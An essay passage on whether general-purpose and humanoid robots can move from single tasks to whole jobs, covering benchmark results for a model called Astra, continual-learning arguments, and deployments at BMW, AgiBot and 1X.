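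Whether this is the better buy depends mainly on volume. Suppose rearranging a site costs $1 million more than buying general-purpose robots, but saves five cents on every item handled. It pays for itself after

$1,000,000 ÷ $0.05 = 20 million items.

A warehouse that handles 100,000 items a day reaches 20 million in 200 days, but a shop that handles 500 a day would need about 110 years and would change its products and floor plan many times before then.

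Specialised machines will therefore probably keep doing steady, plentiful work, even if general-purpose robots become capable of it. General-purpose robots would be left with jobs that change too often or happen too rarely to justify a special machine, such as handling the last quarter of Amazon's item types or cleaning a particular flat. These jobs require the most from a robot's body, because nobody can choose its hands, reach or strength to suit one task.

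## From doing tasks to holding a job

Premise 6 of the extrapolation argument is that enough tasks add up to a job. AgiBot ran a small public test of this around the start of November 2026, putting six humanoids to work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* reports that together they completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings and 147 coffees. Four robots did adequately. The shelf-patrol robot couldn't restock as fast as customers bought things. The cleaning robot came to a full rubbish bin, turned off its route, left the shop and didn't return to its post.

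A human cleaner would have emptied the bin or told someone it was full. Telling someone takes no dexterity, so more practice at wiping tables would not have helped.

### What the job adds

A hotel cleaner makes beds, scrubs baths, empties bins and replaces towels. The job also requires six abilities that apply to all of these tasks:

- Understanding loose instructions means working out what "do 214, they're staying another night" requires, including what to leave alone.
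- Remembering means keeping track of which rooms are finished, where the spare pillows are and what is still soaking.
- Noticing side effects means seeing that wiping the desk has pushed a phone to its edge, or that a tap is still running.
- Learning on site means picking up a new coffee machine or a new way of folding towels after seeing it once or twice.
- Keeping people safe means allowing for a child who runs in or a guest who may slip on a wet floor.
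- Knowing when to ask for help means recognising that a stain or a jammed window is too difficult before making it worse.

### A breakfast test with a running clock

Robots have become much better at understanding what people mean. In the trials described at the start, one system followed every indirect instruction it received. But each of those instructions had a single goal, whereas "make breakfast" has many acceptable results and includes duties nobody mentions, such as closing the fridge.

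*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* bases its prototype test on such requests. GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated AgiBot robot, without any demonstrations, in a simulated one-bedroom flat where food cooks, sinks fill and doors swing, even while the model is processing.

The team also sketched how a judge might score breakfast for someone who has to leave in 15 minutes. Toast alone is worth 0.5, egg and toast 0.8, and egg, toast and coffee 1.0. The value stays whole for 15 minutes, then falls steadily to zero at 30. If the two numbers multiply, egg and toast after 10 minutes scores 0.8, while the full breakfast after 25 minutes scores

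1.0 × (30 − 25) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.33.

The judge also sets deadlines for the unspoken duties, such as one minute to close the fridge and two minutes to turn off an empty burner. Older tests require less. In one from the BEHAVIOR-1K household suite, bacon still counts as cooked after it has burned, and the robot doesn't have to turn off the stove.

Astra's failures in the flat were of several kinds:

- It put milk in the fridge, then carried fruit to the table and left the fridge door open for nearly eight minutes.
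- While it moved a book, its arm knocked other things off the desk and its elbow pushed the monitor out of place.
- It held the fridge open with one hand, but the door blocked its other arm from reaching the bacon. When it let go to reach in, the door swung shut.
- It kept pushing a tap handle that needed turning, until the sink overflowed.
- It correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but acted about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred.

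A faster model would probably have saved the egg. It might still have left the fridge open, since eight minutes was plenty of time to notice. Engineers could add a program that checks the fridge every minute, but they would need others for taps, candles and irons, which is Descartes's problem of needing a separate mechanism for each case. The team describes only a handful of episodes in one simulated home, which is enough to show that these failures happen but not how often.

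The delay matters for any job with a schedule. The RoboDojo suite normally allows between 8 and 76 seconds of movement per attempt, but Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing on each one. A cleaner who paused that long over each small task wouldn't finish one room in a day.

### Remembering a shift

Memory has improved more than most of the other abilities. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) tested Astra on RoboMME, a suite of 16 simulated tasks that a robot can't solve from the current picture alone. The robot may have to count its own actions, follow a cube hidden under a moving container, or copy a movement it saw in a video.

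The method was simple. The researchers kept each attempt in one long conversation, which included a picture from the main camera for every 0.15 seconds of simulated time and all of Astra's earlier answers. Astra chose each position of the gripper. It succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts, or 92.1%, without any training on the suite. The best trained policy on the public leaderboard scored 60.8%, and people scored 90.5%. Astra's lead over people is small enough to be chance, and the people had an easier interface, in which they chose skills and software carried them out.

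Keeping more pictures helps only a model that can use them. In a version of the test with the human interface, more frequent pictures and a corrected instruction raised Astra's score from 77.8% to 92.3%, but raised the older GPT-4o's score from 30.8% to only 31.9%.

Jedlicki and colleagues examined all 63 failures, and few looked like forgetting. In 23 of them, Astra pushed a cube to its target and declared the task finished with its gripper still closed or holding the pushing stick, although the test required an open gripper. In another 23, it had to press a button on a particular arrival of a moving cube, such as the second, but it pressed too late or touched the button by accident. The researchers did not check Astra's counts against the cube's movements, so some of these failures could be counting errors.

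The main limitation is duration. RoboMME stops an attempt after 1,300 steps at 20 steps a second, which is 65 seconds of movement. An eight-hour shift is over 400 times as long. At one picture every 0.15 seconds it would produce

8 × 3,600 ÷ 0.15 = 192,000 pictures,

compared with 148 in a typical attempt. At the study's rate of roughly 110 tokens per picture, that comes to about 21 million tokens, which the model would have to take into account at every decision. A working robot therefore has to throw most of its record away and keep notes. A list of finished rooms is easy to keep. It's much harder to know at nine in the morning that the place where someone put down a key will matter at three in the afternoon, and RoboMME doesn't test that.

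### People nearby, and when to ask for help

Companies have mostly protected people by keeping them away from robots. Amazon's Vulcan works in a zone without people, as Epoch AI notes. 1X's home robot NEO can't have such a zone, so the company gave it a soft body weighing 30 kilograms and won't let it cook at first, according to the Czech outlet Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. These precautions are sensible, but they remove part of the job. A robot doing a hotel cleaner's job would need evidence from many thousands of hours among guests, for the same reason that Waymo needed millions of miles of driving.

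Vulcan also calls a person when it can't handle an item. The rule for when to do so is easy to write down. If continuing alone has a chance p of causing damage that costs L, and help costs c, the robot should ask whenever

pL > c.

If a robot's question takes five minutes of an attendant's time, at $20 an hour, asking costs about $1.67. So if the robot is about to move a $50 lamp and has more than a 3.3% chance of breaking it, it should ask first. If it might injure someone, it should ask at a far lower probability.

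Estimating p is the hard part. In 25 of the 63 failures in the memory study, Astra declared the task complete when it wasn't, and a robot that wrongly concludes it has succeeded has no reason to ask for help. Vulcan's narrow job makes the estimate easier, because its engineers have seen most of the ways a grasp can go wrong. Since a robot that constantly asks for help is no use either, a good test for a general-purpose worker would count both the times it failed to ask and the times it asked unnecessarily.

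### Jin's case against pre-training alone

Learning on site is the most disputed of the six abilities, because some researchers think it requires a different approach from today's. Jun Jin, a roboticist at the University of Alberta, made this case in a talk in May 2026. Jin (2026), in *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, whose full text he posted under the name jimchris, accepts that pre-training helps. His argument is that it can't be enough:

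1. The physical world is far larger than any robot's memory and computing power, and it keeps changing. (Researchers call this the big world hypothesis.)
2. No collection of recordings made in advance can cover it.
3. Small physical changes, such as a slippery handle or a worn tool, can change which movement works. Robots will therefore keep meeting situations unlike their training.
4. Reinforcement learning after pre-training repairs one task at a time. Somebody has to define success, pay for failed attempts and tell the robot that the task has changed, and the new training may damage old skills.
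5. A general-purpose robot must therefore go on learning from its own work.

Jin uses "effective experience" to mean the part of a robot's experience that is useful for learning. More hours of work don't necessarily add to it, because ten thousand easy successes may teach a robot nothing, while one failure followed by a human correction may improve many later tasks. He also thinks robots should forget on purpose, and keep a memory or skill only if the mistakes it prevents outweigh the work of storing and searching it.

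Jin's proposed test would run as one continuous stream. The evaluator would secretly change objects, layouts or a user's preferences, and nobody would tell the robot when a new task had begun. The robot's regret at each moment is how much better the best available alternative would have done from the same position, whether that is a specialised policy, a recovery routine or a person. For example, if a shelf-stocking robot places 40 items an hour and the best alternative would place 50, its regret is 10 items an hour. Suppose new packaging then raises the regret to 30. If the robot is learning from experience in his sense, the next change of packaging should raise its regret by less and for less time. Jin knows of no existing test that works this way.

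Other researchers share parts of this view. *From Generalists to Specialists*, from the University of Southern California's robotics group RASC, argues that human labels, demonstrations and resets can't cover the variety of real places, so robots will have to improve by themselves during deployment. According to KrASIA's *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs*, AgiBot's chief scientist also wants a learning loop in real deployments, though his employer would benefit because it has many robots out collecting experience.

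The step from the second point to the third is weaker than it looks. A robot doesn't need recordings of every situation if it has learned parts it can combine, as the housework calculation showed with 300 parts and six million cases. People likewise understand sentences they have never heard. Jin replies that language models always process the same kind of tokens, while a robot has to deal with friction, delays and damage it can't undo. That difference does make generalising harder, but not impossible.

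A job also involves only a small part of the world. A hotel may have 200 nearly identical rooms, and a robot that arrived with good general skills might need to learn only the building, the house rules and a few appliances. Jin's conclusion that nobody can specify a robot's abilities offline once and for all could be true even if the robot needed only an afternoon to learn each new site.

### Keeping skills outside the model

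*Teach and Grow* proposes a way to learn on site without retraining anything. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, object to what they call the retraining tax. If a robot can't handle one unfamiliar bowl, engineers have to collect data, retrain the whole network and check that everything else still works. Their system, which uses Astra, keeps the network fixed and stores what it learns as separate skills:

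1. A person demonstrates the task a few times.
2. Astra compares the demonstrations and works out the subgoals they share, such as "the towel is in the bag".
3. For each subgoal it writes a skill block. The block records what should change, when it applies, the general strategy, how to find the relevant objects, which controllers can do the moving, how to check the result and what to try if it fails.
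4. The robot carries out one block at a time, working out the positions afresh from its cameras, and checks the result before continuing.
5. Blocks that pass their checks go into a skill library. Failures and repairs go into a separate memory as short written notes.

Because a block doesn't store the arm's exact path, the robot can use it on a different towel in a different bathroom. People can also read and correct the block, unlike a change to billions of parameters. The system succeeded in 99.9% of attempts on four parts of the simulated LIBERO suite, and in 92.4% when the conditions varied.

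Nie and colleagues also propose a scaling law for experience:

D(X) = D∞ + B · X^(−β)

D is the amount of teaching a new but related task needs, and D∞ is the part that no amount of experience removes. X is the robot's useful experience, with each past episode weighted from 0 to 1 by how reliable and reusable it is. B and β are constants. A similar formula describes errors on future tasks. If β were 0.3, halving the avoidable teaching would take ten times as much useful experience. Nobody has measured β yet, but if it were near zero, a robot's hundredth task would take almost as much teaching as its first.

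The LIBERO scores don't settle this, because Astra already exceeded 95% on that family of tests when the joint research team simply let it study the demonstrations. A more informative experiment would be to teach one robot 100 hotel tasks in sequence and record how long the teacher spends on each.

### Are examples at run time enough?

The opposing view is that a strong enough model needs no continual learning, because people can put the information it needs into its context, a little like briefing a new cleaner on the first morning. Several results described earlier support this view. GEN-1.5 attempted new tasks after a single recording, and a record of one earlier success made Astra much faster at pressing an elevator button. Before doing any work on one of the real robots in the October study, Astra prepared its own guide to the robot by reading the manufacturer's documents and querying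 the sensors and controllers without moving the arms.

But the examples have to be close to the job. On RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, which had no demonstrations of their own, Astra used notes made from the other groups of tasks and did worse than on any other group. In the simulated flat, where it had no examples, it never worked out how to use the tap.

It is also unclear how well models learn from their own attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and the first results suggested that they struggle to improve with experience. These results predate Astra, and a board game has no friction or breakages, so they may be weak evidence about current robots.

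The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A robot that saves notes after each shift and reads them the next morning is learning from experience, even though its weights never change, and Jin's design already includes an external memory and skill library. They still disagree about whether written notes can hold everything a robot must learn on the job. Notes can record that the tap in room 214 turns to the left, but probably not the exact pressure that removes limescale without scratching the chrome, which people learn with their hands. To learn that, a robot may need practice that changes a trained policy, as in the reinforcement learning described earlier. If so, the simple path needs an extra component, though the parts for it already exist.

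### What robots are employed to do

In February 2026 Epoch AI rated 14 tasks by how far robots had progressed from the laboratory to paid work.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In production | picking varied goods in a warehouse, inspecting under water |
| Pilot | carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Works in the lab | sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
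| Serious limits even in the lab | connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |

A hotel cleaner's chores are spread over several rows, and robots' progress on the whole job is limited by the hardest chore it requires. Robots can make a bed in the lab, but none had been shown taking a full bag out of an indoor bin and tying it. A one-armed robot from Loki Robotics carried bags out of a building by lift but couldn't close them. Loki said its robots had worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, with remote operators handling many of the unusual cases.

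Progress since then has been uneven. Figure's Helix 2.5 trial in 30 homes provides better evidence that robots can tidy and make beds, though they failed almost half the time. Tau sells whole-home cleaning, but people control the robots. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that humanoid shipments roughly quadrupled in 2026, although most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. The clearest progress is in factories, where several humanoids have now worked long enough to build up a record of hours on the job.

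### One task at BMW

The best-known case is Figure 02 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW Group reports that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday over ten months in 2025 and helped build more than 30,000 cars. Assembly Magazine (2025) attributes the 1,250 operating hours mentioned earlier to two robots.

Figure's robots at BMW had one task, taking sheet-metal parts from a rack and placing them on a fixture for welding. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot had to place three parts to within 5 millimetres and complete each cycle in no more than 84 seconds. Figure's targets were more than 99% correct cycles per shift and no human interventions, but it published these targets without the results.

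At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours is 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds. At the required pace, the work would have taken 700 hours. The robots may have spent the other 550 hours waiting for the line, so they weren't necessarily slow, but hours of operation can overstate the work done. A 99% success rate would have allowed 300 faulty cycles.

BMW also prepared the site with extra barriers and partitions and better 5G coverage, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Physical AI Arrives*. BMW says the move from laboratory to production went faster than expected. Still, a robot that loads the same parts behind a barrier is close to the automaton end of the scale, whatever its shape. In June 2026, BMW Group (2026) announced a second task, in which the newer Figure 03 sorts mixed parts into the order the assembly line needs. This would be a better test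 of generality if the same robot kept doing the first job too.

### Counting hours and interventions

Reports on newer deployments give more figures. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes Kuavo humanoids loading parts at a Chinese wheel-bearing maker. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* covers a wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid. Pudong New Area government's *From stage to factory floor* (2026) reports on AgiBot's robots at an electronics plant.

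| Robots and job | Time worked | Output | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading metal parts | 1,250 hours in ten months | over 90,000 parts | targets only |
| Kuavo, loading bearing parts | about 1,000 hours in a year | over 60,000 parts | over 98% success |
| Humanoid's HMND 01, moving containers | over 8 hours | 60 an hour | over 90% success |
| AgiBot, electronics line | 8 hours | 2,283 items | no errors or interventions |
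| AgiBot, convenience store | 24 hours, six robots | 1,730 tasks | two robots of six failed |

AgiBot has proposed a measure that would make such reports easier to compare. *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments* (O'Shei, 2026) explains that it multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a person's. The Kuavo figures show why this is useful. A skilled worker loads a part in about 15 seconds, so one person could have loaded all 60,000 in 250 hours, or about six working weeks, while about 15 robots took a year. If the 1,000 hours are the total for all the robots, each worked less than two working weeks on average. At 60 parts an hour, a 2% failure rate means more than one failure per hour of operation.

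The two AgiBot rows suggest what separates a task from a job. AgiBot's robots made no mistakes on a production line that repeatedly brought them the same kind of item, but some months later two of six couldn't cope in a shop. AgiBot argues that its machines are most valuable where tasks change often and surroundings are less structured, because conventional automation is already very good at fast, fixed work. AgiBot is probably right about the market, but its best reliability figures come from fixed work.

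An employer can also narrow the job until a robot can do it. In January 2026 the Chinese start-up Galbot opened a shop in Shanghai with a robot as its only employee, according to the Shanghai government's *Robot-run store debuts in Shanghai* (2026). The robot recommends products, fetches drinks and takes payment. The shop covers nine square metres, so the robot has little to remember and little space to navigate. Arrangements like this may become common, and they require a robot far less capable than a general-purpose worker.

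### NEO and its remote experts

1X is selling its home robot, NEO, before it can do the job alone. 1X (2026) says that customers ordered more than 10,000 NEOs in the first five days, and that it planned to ship the first ones in 2026. Smartmania reports that early owners should expect the robot to do only basic chores by itself, and that they can book a session with a remote 1X operator for anything else. Even with a person controlling it, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water in an early press test and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

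The owner has to approve each session, and rings of light on the robot's head change colour while somebody is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. But a robot that isn't allowed into the bathroom can't clean it, so protecting privacy also reduces the work the robot can do.

In effect, the remote employee supplies most of the six abilities on the list. If each of 10,000 robots needed one hour of this help a week, 1X would need 250 full-time experts. At an assumed $20 an hour, the help would cost about $87 per robot per month, out of a $500 subscription. The sessions would also produce about 520,000 hours of recordings from real homes a year, roughly as many hours as Generalist AI had collected by April 2026. 1X expects the robots to learn from these sessions and need less help over time. Tracking expert hours per robot per month would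 reveal whether they do, and would measure progress towards holding a job better than counting robots sold.
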